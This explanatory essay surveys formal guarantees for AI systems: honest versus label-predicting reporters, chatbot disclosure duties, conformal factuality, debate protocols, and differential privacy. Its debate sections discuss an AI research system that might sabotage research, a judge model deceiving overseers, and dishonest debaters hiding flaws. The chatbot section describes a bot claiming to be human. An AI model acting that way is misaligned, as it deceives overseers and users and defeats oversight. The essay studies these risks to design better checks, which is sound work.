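If training covers only scenarios that people judge correctly, both reporters match every label, so the labels cannot distinguish them. If training also includes the picture scenario, which people misjudge, it penalizes the honest reporter for answering correctly. More labels of the same kind therefore cannot favour the honest reporter.

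Which reporter emerges then depends on other features of training, such as a preference for simpler networks. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to make training favour the honest reporter, and for each they described a situation in which training might still produce the other one. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show that real systems would learn to predict labels. The successes of probes don't show that real systems would report honestly either, because researchers tested the probes on facts people already know, such as whether the Earth is round.

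Engineers can sometimes get correct labels by staging the theft themselves or by putting a scale under the diamond. The scale serves the same purpose as a better sensor for Jackson's lift. These measures help only with tricks that somebody has thought of, and the problem is most serious when a system can do things that people can't understand.

### Are you a robot?

Developers always know that their chatbot is a chatbot, so a duty to tell users this avoids the problem of belief. The remaining problem is recognizing when a user is asking whether they are talking to a chatbot.

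In *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), David Gros, Yu Li and Zhou Yu collected more than 2,500 ways of asking whether one is talking to a machine, and more than 2,500 similar utterances for which a simple confirmation would be wrong or insufficient. They trained classifiers to tell the two apart. They also tested a research chatbot and the voice assistants of Amazon and Google on such questions, and these systems often failed to confirm that they were not human.

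A developer could connect such a classifier g to a fixed reply:

if g(x) = yes, then the reply is "I am an AI."

Ordinary program verification can prove that the software obeys this rule. As with the stop-sign detector, the proof covers only the questions that g recognizes, and developers have to use labelled questions to measure how many it misses. The labels also need a guideline. If a user asks, "Are you the same person I spoke to yesterday?", "No" is true but suggests that a different person is answering now. If a user has asked the chatbot to play a pirate and then asks the pirate whether he is human, it is unclear whether the user wants to know.

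### Sentences and numerical regions

Marco Casadio and colleagues, in *NLP Verification* (2024), tried to prove that a classifier recognizes the question however a user words it. Certified robustness for images relies on tiny changes to pixels, but a sentence can't change by a tiny amount, because altering even one letter produces a different string. However, a language model can turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and usually gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The classifier works on these vectors, which can change by any amount, however small.

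Casadio and colleagues start from a sentence in the dataset and generate variations, from typing errors to complete paraphrases. They convert all of them into vectors and draw a box that contains these vectors. A solver then tries to prove that

f(z) = "asks about identity" for every vector z in the box,

where f is the classifier. The formula is exact, but it concerns vectors, and the duty concerns questions. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. A box contains infinitely many vectors that no sentence produces. A new paraphrase may fall outside every box, so that the proof says nothing about it. A sentence with a different meaning may fall inside, and then the proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

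Larger boxes include more paraphrases, but they are harder to verify and more likely to include sentences that don't belong. Even a large box can exclude many paraphrases. Suppose each vector has 30 numbers, and each number in a new paraphrase's vector has a 99 percent chance of falling within the box's range. If these chances were independent, the paraphrase would be inside the box only 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent, of the time. With 384 numbers, it would be inside 2 percent of the time. The numbers in real vectors are not independent, so the actual share has to be found by testing. Casadio and colleagues therefore measure how many unseen paraphrases fall inside the verified boxes, and whether sentences from the opposite class do. Someone also has to check that the generated paraphrases keep the meaning of the original question.

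### A notice that is always visible

If a company tells every user in advance that they are dealing with an AI, it does not have to recognize when a user asks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed that they are dealing with an AI system, at the latest when the interaction begins. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or to certain systems that the law authorizes for fighting crime.

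The simplest way to comply on a website is a permanent notice, such as "You are talking to an AI", above the conversation. The requirement on the software is then that

in every state in which the window shows a message from the chatbot, it also shows the notice.

An engineer can define both conditions in terms of the program that draws the window and prove that the rule holds for every conversation, in any language, without a classifier or a labelled sentence. The telephone equivalent is a recorded announcement that always plays before the chatbot speaks.

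The proof still assumes that the screen works and that nothing covers the notice. Another empirical premise is that users notice and understand it, which the company can test by asking a sample of them. That test relies on people's answers, but the company needs it only once for each design. "Clearly" and "obvious" have no formal definition, so regulators and courts will have to interpret them. But a company that always shows the notice doesn't need to argue that its chatbot is obviously a machine.

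A notice does not stop the chatbot from writing "Ignore the banner, I'm a person." To prevent that, the company would again need a classifier, which would have to check the chatbot's messages and recognize every way of claiming to be human. Also, if a fraudster copies the chatbot's messages into a dating site, the person who reads them there will not see the notice.

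## Factual answers: probability guarantees measured against human labels

Nobody has a formula that identifies true sentences, but a statistical method called conformal prediction can limit how often a system makes errors, with people deciding what counts as an error. The method relies on a calibration set of labelled examples that weren't used to train the system. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to give a guarantee for language models' answers.

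### From labelled claims to a threshold

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot who Abraham Lincoln was. The model answers, splits its answer into separate claims, and gives each claim a score. In the version that worked best, the model writes five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them support the claim. For calibration questions, people also label each claim. The result might look like this:

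| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He was the 16th US president | 5 | correct |
| He led the country during the Civil War | 4 | correct |
| He was born in Idaho | 2 | false |
| He had worked as a lawyer | 1 | correct |

If the system deletes every claim that scores 2 or less, it removes all the false claims and one correct one. The lowest threshold that works for this question, r, is therefore 2, the highest score of any false claim. Each calibration question has its own r, which is below all the scores if the answer contains no false claims.

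The system puts the n values of r in increasing order and takes as its threshold the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration questions and an error target of 10 percent, k is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value. For each new question, the system deletes every claim that scores no higher than the threshold, and the model turns the rest into prose.

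Mohri and Hashimoto prove that

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from one source meet this condition. The new question's r is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 100 values, so it is one of the lowest 90 with a probability of 90 percent. Whenever it is, the threshold removes all the false claims. The argument fails if users move on to other subjects after calibration, or if attackers choose questions that the model gets wrong.

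The theorem would hold even if the scores were random, but the system would have to delete far more text. In the stop-sign example, mistakes by the second network weakened the guarantee, whereas here poor scores only make the answers shorter. An answer with no claims left counts as correct, much as an empty list satisfied the careless sorting specification.

The 90 percent is also an average over questions, so the rate could be 99 percent for famous people and 60 percent for obscure ones. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the questions are independent and no values of r tie, about 6 percent of calibration sets of this size produce a threshold whose true success rate is below 85 percent. Very low error rates require many labelled questions, because α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A target of one faulty answer in a million would need at least 999,999.

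### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets:

| Questions | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of people | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Google searches | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

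They also randomly split each dataset in half 1,000 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The average success rate was close to the target, but the standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points.

In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method deleted his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept his newspaper work and his books, so the answer was still useful. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It gave i⁻²⁵ as i instead of −i and got a total of 3i. The method deleted the faulty step and left the reader to finish the sum. Such a partial solution counts as correct, so the 90 percent in the table is not the share of problems solved.

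The theorem covers the prose only if the model adds and removes no claims when it joins the remaining ones. Mohri and Hashimoto state this assumption and prompt GPT-4 to follow it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that this kind of repair can introduce new false claims, and that deletion often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful. It proposes calibrating how the model generates answers, so that nothing has to be deleted afterwards.

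Deletion causes a problem in reasoning, where a correct step may depend on a deleted one. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a stricter standard, coherent factuality, under which the remaining steps must also support one another, but notes that the method assumes somebody knows which steps depend on which. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) retains most claims by letting the promised probability vary with the question, down to about 50 percent. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the same work also provides guarantees for separate groups of questions.

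Better scoring also helps. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compares ways of scoring claims when a model can look up documents, and finds that the method's effectiveness depends critically on which one is used. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), which adapts the approach to summaries, notes that a stronger model also helps because it makes fewer false claims.

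### What "correct" means in the theorem

In the theorem, a claim is correct if a reference text entails it. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest that the reference could be the Wikipedia pages on the subject, or everything that Google can find. If Wikipedia is the reference and has a person's birth date wrong, an answer that repeats the date counts as correct.

Someone also has to judge whether the reference entails the claim. Mohri and Hashimoto note that experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker could do this, and the theorem holds for any of them as long as the verdict is yes or no. They labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research. They labelled each claim factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted both factual and subjective claims as correct, so "Lincoln was the greatest president"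 would pass. A company that wanted to remove opinions would count subjective claims as incorrect and get a different threshold from the same answers.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows a trained entailment model to label answers as factual or not. The probability in the theorem is then the probability that this model would label the answer factual, so someone has to measure how often the model is wrong.

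Labelling errors weaken the guarantee. If δ is the probability that the labeller would accept the shortened answer even though it contains a false claim, then the answer is free of false claims with a probability of at least 1 − α − δ. For example, if α is 10 percent and δ is 5 percent, the guarantee falls from 90 to 85 percent. Measuring δ requires a more reliable source than the labels, such as a birth certificate, and there may be none where people cannot see the truth, as with the stolen diamond.

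### When doctors disagree

The bound still assumes that each claim is either true or false. In some fields, experts disagree and nobody can establish who is right. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) studies photographs of skin conditions from 1,949 cases, with 419 possible diagnoses. Conformal prediction produces a list of diagnoses that should include the right one with a chosen probability. Finding out which diagnosis is right may require invasive tests, so several dermatologists ranked the conditions they considered plausible.

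Researchers usually treat the most popular diagnosis as the truth. Stutz and colleagues instead weight each condition by counting a dermatologist's first choice as 1, the second as ½ and the third as ⅓, then scaling the totals to add up to 100 percent. Suppose two dermatologists rank eczema ahead of psoriasis and a third ranks them the other way round. Eczema gets 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 and psoriasis gets ½ + ½ + 1 = 2, so the weights are 56 and 44 percent. Under the usual practice, eczema is the correct answer, so a list that contains only eczema counts as a complete success even though it leaves out 44 percent of the weight.

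Stutz and colleagues set a target of 73 percent. When they calibrated on the voted diagnoses, the lists contained the voted diagnosis about that often, but on average they covered only 62 percent of the weight the dermatologists gave to possible diagnoses. One list omitted melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that the dermatologists had considered plausible.

The remedy is to draw calibration labels at random according to the weights, so the case above would be labeled eczema 56 percent of the time and psoriasis 44 percent. With ten draws per case, the lists covered 73 percent of the weight on average. The average list grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions because the calibration labels now reflected the experts' disagreement.

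The guarantee also depends on the number of draws per case. With one draw, the original guarantee of 1 − α holds. Several draws make the result less dependent on luck, but the calibration set then contains several copies of each case while the new case appears only once, so the examples are no longer exchangeable. For this version, Stutz and colleagues prove only 1 − 2α, or 46 percent for a target of 73 percent, though the measured rate stayed close to the target. Setting aside part of the calibration data recovers nearly all of the lost guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) recovers the full 1 − α with a different statistic.

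Even the improved guarantee describes what dermatologists would say, not what the patient has, which Stutz and colleagues say is the best one can hope for when nobody observes the true condition. The guarantee also depends on the choice of weights, and would change if a second opinion counted as ⅓ instead of ½. Some of the disagreement may come from missing information, since doctors who label photographs can't question the patient or order further tests, as *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023) points out. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random when the answers are uncertain enough.

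The same approach would work for factual claims. If several people label each calibration answer and the system uses one randomly chosen person's labels, the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α that a randomly chosen labeller would accept a new answer in full.

### Debate before a human judge

All of this assumes that people can label whole answers, which is impractical for a contract of several hundred pages. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) ask how much people would have to check if two AI systems argued about the result. Their proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step, and assume nothing about how it reaches its answers.

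In the simplest version, debater A carries out a long task and writes down every step. Debater B points to one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, an honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is.

Human judges sometimes disagree, so a second theorem lets the oracle answer with probabilities. Suppose A is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and has instructions to exclude those with clear methodological flaws. A excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If B objects, human raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

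The theorem requires that the final result not be too sensitive to individual judgements. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final result must shift by less than Kε, for some number K. If the instructions lead to yes, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5; if they lead to no, a dishonest A wins with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate roughly 130 times and taking the majority result would raise the probability of a correct result from 60 percent to 99 percent.

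The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the task. With K = 1, the protocol as written still consults the oracle about 20 million times on the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and the researchers checked a version with different constants in Lean, but the theorem doesn't show that a few raters are enough.

The guarantee also does not show that the raters are right. "Yes" means that the instructions would lead to yes if people judged every step. If most raters overlook a certain statistical error, an honest debater has to predict that they will overlook it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible and leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that people could,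 in principle, check the whole argument step by step.

Without that last condition, a dishonest debater might give an argument with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a theorem aimed at this problem. In this form of debate, one debater breaks the question into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability of each.

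### Evidence about the judge

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on such a theorem. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Their sketch, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They do not think anyone can yet make the argument convincingly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that none of the alignment safety case work it cites has been formally peer reviewed.

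Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to cancel out during training, so they want evidence that systematic mistakes are rare. Developers could hold trial debates on mathematical questions and compare the verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well in mathematics may do worse elsewhere. On questions without known answers, developers could test whether judges show known biases, although this would miss biases that nobody has identified. It is also unclear how rare mistakes must be. In experiments so far, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when that advantage was smaller or absent.

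Human judges are slow, so in the sketch a model imitates them during training. The developer then also needs evidence that the model's verdicts match human verdicts and that the model isn't deliberately misrepresenting them, perhaps to help the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the model is capable of such deception, but they are unsure this would work for a very capable model.

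Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater could also exploit a term with no fixed definition by using it in different senses in different parts of an argument. In the caffeine review, "improves learning" might mean higher exam marks in one step and feeling more alert in another. Cross-examination can expose this by questioning separate copies of the debater that can't see each other's answers. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues includes cross-examination, but the prover-estimator protocol does not, so a judge in the latter who sees only one of the two steps may find nothing wrong with that step.

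## Differential privacy: a formal definition that replaced an everyday word

In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) gave a mathematical definition of privacy, now known as differential privacy. Engineers can prove that a method meets it without a labelled example or a classifier. The US Census Bureau has used it to publish statistics, and Google has used it to train a language model. The definition covers less than the everyday word "privacy", which seems about as hard to define as "harm". Whether passing on a fact violates someone's privacy depends on who tells whom, and people disagree about the answer. Differential privacy is still probably the best counterexample to the view that everyday concepts cannot be formalized.

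### The definition and two coins

Suppose a database x has one entry per person, and a method M publishes a result computed from x with some random noise. Let x′ be the same database with one person's entry changed to anything else. M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) = t] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = t]

for every such pair of databases and every possible result t. In words, changing one person's entry can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e^ε. If ε is 0, the result does not depend on the data at all.

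Randomized response, a survey method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, is a simple example. A researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever shoplifted. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

A shoplifter says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and anyone else says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for "no", with the roles reversed, so e^ε is 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a person has shoplifted, hearing that person say "yes" should raise the estimate to 43 percent. Knowing everything about the other 999 people doesn't help, because their coins are independent of this person's.

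The researcher can still estimate the fraction p of people who have shoplifted, because the expected share of "yes" answers is ¾p + ¼(1 − p), or ¼ + ½p. If 350 of the 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate of p is 20 percent, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If everyone had answered truthfully, the standard error would have been about 1.3 percentage points.

The guarantee rests on the empirical assumptions that the coins are fair and secret and that people follow the instructions. Someone who ignores the coins and always tells the truth has no protection. Researchers can test whether a coin is fair by flipping it many times. Nobody has to judge whether shoplifting is a sensitive subject, because the proof is the same for any yes-or-no question.

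Dwork and colleagues study a more accurate arrangement, in which a trusted server collects the true answers and adds noise only to the total. One person can change the total by at most 1, so noise y with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|y|) is enough. With ε = ln 3, the typical error is about 1.3 people, compared with 27 for the coins. This arrangement also assumes that the server keeps the true answers secret.

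*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) contrasts differential privacy with data sanitization, in which software finds and removes private details. The software has to recognize private information, and it may miss a social security number written out in words. Differential privacy protects every entry equally, whatever it contains, so it doesn't depend on recognizing private information. It also doesn't need anyone to supply the causal model, default action and values that the formal definitions of harm require.

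### What people had to choose

Dwork and colleagues decided that some inferences about a person do not violate that person's privacy. Suppose a study links smoking to heart disease, and an insurer who knows that a woman smokes raises her premium. She may well feel exposed, but their definition does not count this as a violation, because the insurer would have learned the same thing if she had stayed out of the study.

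The data can't be useful without some exemption like this. With 1,000 people and an ε of 0.0001, changing all 1,000 entries one after another would change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1, so the published results would look nearly the same whether everybody smoked or nobody did. Because of the exemption, though, a differentially private survey can reveal that almost everyone in a small religious community holds an unpopular view, which exposes members who never took part.

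The size of ε is also a choice. Dwork and colleagues call it "a parameter chosen by policy".

| ε | Largest factor by which one entry can change a probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 (the two coins) | 3 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 8 | about 3,000 |
| 16 | about 8.9 million |

A proof can be equally valid for every row, but the last two rows guarantee very little privacy. Brown and colleagues note that the actual leakage is often smaller than the provable bound. Privacy loss also accumulates across separate releases. If someone answers the shoplifting question ten times with fresh coin flips, the bound is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so somebody has to set a limit on the total loss from all releases.

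The strength of the guarantee also depends on the unit it protects. In a table with one row per patient, the natural unit is the patient. But a pharmacy's table may have one row per purchase, and a customer who buys insulin every week has 52 rows a year. Protecting each purchase with an ε of 0.1 guarantees an ε of only 5.2 for the whole year's purchases, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 180. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, point out the same weakness in most work on training models, which protects single examples even when one user has contributed many.

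### The 2020 US census

Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep people anonymous in the data it publishes. The bureau introduced differential privacy for the 2020 census so it could release figures for areas as small as a block, according to Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*. Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the bureau added noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state totals that determine seats in Congress.

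Exact state totals do not satisfy the definition for any finite ε. If one person moves from Ohio to Texas, the probability of publishing the old totals drops from 1 to 0. The risk to that person is tiny, because an attacker would need to know about almost everyone else in the state. Publishing exact totals therefore seems sensible, but someone had to decide that their accuracy mattered more than the guarantee.

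In the detailed figures, noise of a given size matters most in small places. If ε is 0.5 for a single count, for example, the typical error is about 2.8 people, which is negligible for a city of 100,000 but large for a block with three elderly residents.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion", including older methods the bureau had used for decades. The bureau may now publish coarser figures or withhold them. A department spokesperson said indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the data. John Abowd, a former chief scientist at the bureau, expects most political mapmakers to find the coarser data unusable. Health policy researchers could also lose detail from the American Community Survey, according to *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026).

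Some conservative groups believe that the bureau's methods favour Democrats. Several statisticians and economists told Talking Points Memo that this claim is based on misinformation. One of the groups, America First Legal, is leading a lawsuit to keep the methods out of the 2030 census and have the 2020 figures revised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026). A proof about ε cannot settle this dispute, which is over how accurate the figures should be and for whom.

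### Secrets without an owner

A census has a fairly obvious entry for each person, but a collection of text does not. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob passes the news on to Charlie. Bob's message to Charlie remains even after removing everything Alice wrote, or her whole conversation with Bob. A guarantee that protects all the text written by any one user therefore doesn't protect Alice's secret, even though it holds as stated.

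A guarantee of ε for one entry becomes kε for a group of k entries, so it weakens as more entries contain the same secret. More than 300 journalists corresponded about the Panama Papers, a leak of documents on offshore companies, for over a year before publishing. With an ε of 2 per journalist, the bound for all of them would be over 600, which is no protection, even though sharing the investigation among that many people didn't make it less secret.

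Brown and colleagues would ideally like "secret-level" privacy, meaning that a model would hardly change if every mention of a secret were removed from its training text. To apply that definition, someone would have to recognize which messages refer to Alice's divorce, including one that only asks who will get custody of the children. Differential privacy avoids that problem. Brown and colleagues recommend training language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use, but someone would have to identify that text too.

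### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. In ordinary training, software repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its predictions on a batch of examples. In private training, the software calculates the adjustment for each example separately, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size, adds them up, and adds random noise to the sum before changing the model. Each example can therefore shift the sum by at most the fixed size, just as each respondent can shift a count by at most 1.

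Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model*, state a guarantee with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The second number loosens the definition to

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ,

where S is any set of models that training could produce.

Even with a tiny δ, a program can publish part of its training data in full. The training data here contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. A program that picked one sequence at random and published it would satisfy the formula with a δ of one in 12.7 billion, which is smaller than Google's. Dwork and colleagues used a similar example to explain why they bounded the ratio of the probabilities and not just the difference. Noisy training doesn't fail in this way, but the two published numbers alone do not rule out such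 a failure.

The choice of unit matters more in practice. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM* that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. They would prefer to protect all of a user's data as one unit when it is clear which data belong to which user. Google's data preparation could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For text that appears seven times, the bound is 14, or a factor of about 1.2 million.

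VaultGemma performs much worse than a recent model of similar size, and about as well as one from 2019:

| Percentage correct | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training method. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) includes a closer comparison, between VaultGemma and a Gemma 2 model that was trained on the same data but is twice as large. When the models wrote encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, an automatic check found support for 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3 percent of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 scored 39.1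 percent, although its training ended before the reference articles existed. The check agreed only loosely with human annotators, but they also found more unsupported claims with private training, in a different set of models.

This drawback results partly from working without labels. The training method doesn't distinguish Alice's divorce from the melting point of an obscure compound, so it suppresses both if each appears in a single sequence.

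### Replacing a concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of substitution explication, which means replacing a loose concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists his criteria. The new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one to serve its intended uses, fruitful in further work, and as simple as the other criteria allow. It may depart from ordinary usage. For example, people used to call whales fish, but biologists found it more useful to exclude them. Carnap thought that no explication is the correct one, so each should be judged by whether it serves its purpose.

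Differential privacy has an exact and fairly simple definition, which has been very fruitful. How closely it matches the everyday concept of privacy depends on the data. The match is good for a survey about shoplifting, because each person's secret is in that person's own answer, but bad for a collection of private messages.

Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from imprecise language and disappear when the language improves. His reply is less convincing for privacy, because better language will not remove the risk that strangers learn about Alice's divorce.

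Evidence could show that the formal definition is a poor replacement for the everyday word in a given use. Researchers could invent secrets, have several fictional authors mention each one in different words, and train a model on the text using differential privacy with a small ε. If the model often revealed secrets that people consider private, the definition would be a poor substitute for that kind of text. Researchers could also ask people who have read a company's privacy promise what they think it covers. If most expect it to protect what their friends write about them, the word "private" is misleading them, even if the proof is sound. The definition would also fall short if a rival method leaked no more in such tests and lost less accuracy, though a rival without a proof might do worse against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

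Google prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorized continuations. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested passages that occur at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them word for word, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2. This result does not breach VaultGemma's stated guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. It is also unclear how many of these passages anyone would consider private, since repeated text is often boilerplate such as software licences.

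## Whether every guarantee must end in labels or classifiers

Differential privacy needs no labelled examples, but the guarantee for the shoplifting survey still assumes that the coins are fair and that people follow the instructions. A general argument suggests that every guarantee about the world needs some assumption of this kind. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the assumption must always concern human labels or a tested classifier. The full argument runs as follows:

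1. A proof shows only that one formal statement follows from others.
2. A guarantee about the world contains at least one word that refers to something in the world, such as "pedestrian" or "metre".
3. Such a word gets its meaning from a definition in other words, or from observation and judgement.
4. Definitions run out, because a chain of definitions can neither go on for ever nor return to its starting point.
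5. Every guarantee about the world therefore contains ground terms, and somebody has to establish by observation or judgement that they apply.
6. Observation and judgement mean human labels or tested classifiers.

When a property has no formal definition, it is hard to avoid relying on observation or judgement to guarantee it. But the guarantee doesn't have to rest on labels or classifiers, because people can also observe things with instruments that nobody trained on examples.

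### Testing the premises

Physics looks like the best way around the limit on what proofs can cover. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wants to protect infrastructure from hostile AI with mathematical proof, points to the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known equations govern everything in everyday life. If so, a proof could start from those equations instead of a rough model of a car or a virus. But it would also need the initial arrangement of atoms, which someone would have to measure. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) list proofs from physics among their most ambitious options, but concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on what human cells are like.

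Some words get their meaning without an explicit definition or case-by-case judgements. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1970 that a scientific term such as "electron" means whatever plays the role that a whole theory describes. Physicists test the theory's predictions with instruments rather than by sorting electrons into a labelled set. In other cases, a person's act makes the word apply. A customer who presses "confirm" has thereby confirmed the order, so a rule against shipping unconfirmed orders depends on the button press rather than on anyone's opinion about whether the customer agreed. These examples weaken the premise about where words get their meaning, but evidence is still needed because the theory could be wrong or a child could have pressed the button.

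Dictionaries define words in circles, so it isn't obvious that definitions run out. A circle of definitions can fix how words relate to one another, but not what they refer to. The science writer Martin Gardner imagined explaining "left" by radio to aliens who can't see anything we can see. If the aliens swapped left with right and clockwise with anticlockwise, the definitions linking those words would still be consistent. In 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues reported that cold cobalt nuclei in a magnetic field emit more electrons in one direction than in the other, a pattern that a mirror-image experiment would not reproduce. The aliens could repeat the experiment to find out which side is left. In this case, the definitions end in a physical measurement that doesn't require a labelled example.

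The same is true of stopping distances, which engineers check with a tape measure. A person still has to read the tape, and someone defending the step to labels and classifiers could call that reading a judgement. But if every instrument reading counts as a human label, the claim that guarantees must rest on labels or classifiers becomes true by definition. We could no longer use it to distinguish a guarantee about braking from one about harmful advice, although people disagree far more often about harm than about a tape measurement.

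Somebody has to judge whether a measured quantity is close enough to what people want, as with stopping distances, lists of dangerous DNA and the ε of differential privacy. But this is a judgement about a rule, not a label on an example or the output of a trained model. People can make it once and argue about it in public.

### Two older versions of the argument

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States after its radar detected the rising moon. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, used this incident in "The Limits of Correctness" (1985) to explain what a proof about a program leaves out. Designers always work with a model, a simplified description of the world, and the station's designers had left the moon out of theirs. Even when a program has been proved to fit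 its model, no proof shows that the model fits the world.

Labelled examples would have been one remedy, and a rule about timing could in principle have been another. A radar echo takes about two and a half seconds to return from the moon and about three hundredths of a second from a missile 5,000 kilometres away. But somebody would first have had to think of the moon, and neither instruments nor labels supply that idea.

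In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verification could not guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He reasoned that one can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, so the evidence about what it will do is always empirical.

Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter in reply, complaining that Fetzer was attacking a claim nobody in the field made, since everyone knew that a proof does not prevent a chip from failing. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought that specialists might know this but that the public image of verification suggested otherwise. The logician Jon Barwise accepted that a mathematical model differs from the thing it describes, but pointed out that this is true throughout applied mathematics, so Fetzer's argument would count equally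 against calculating whether a bridge will stand.

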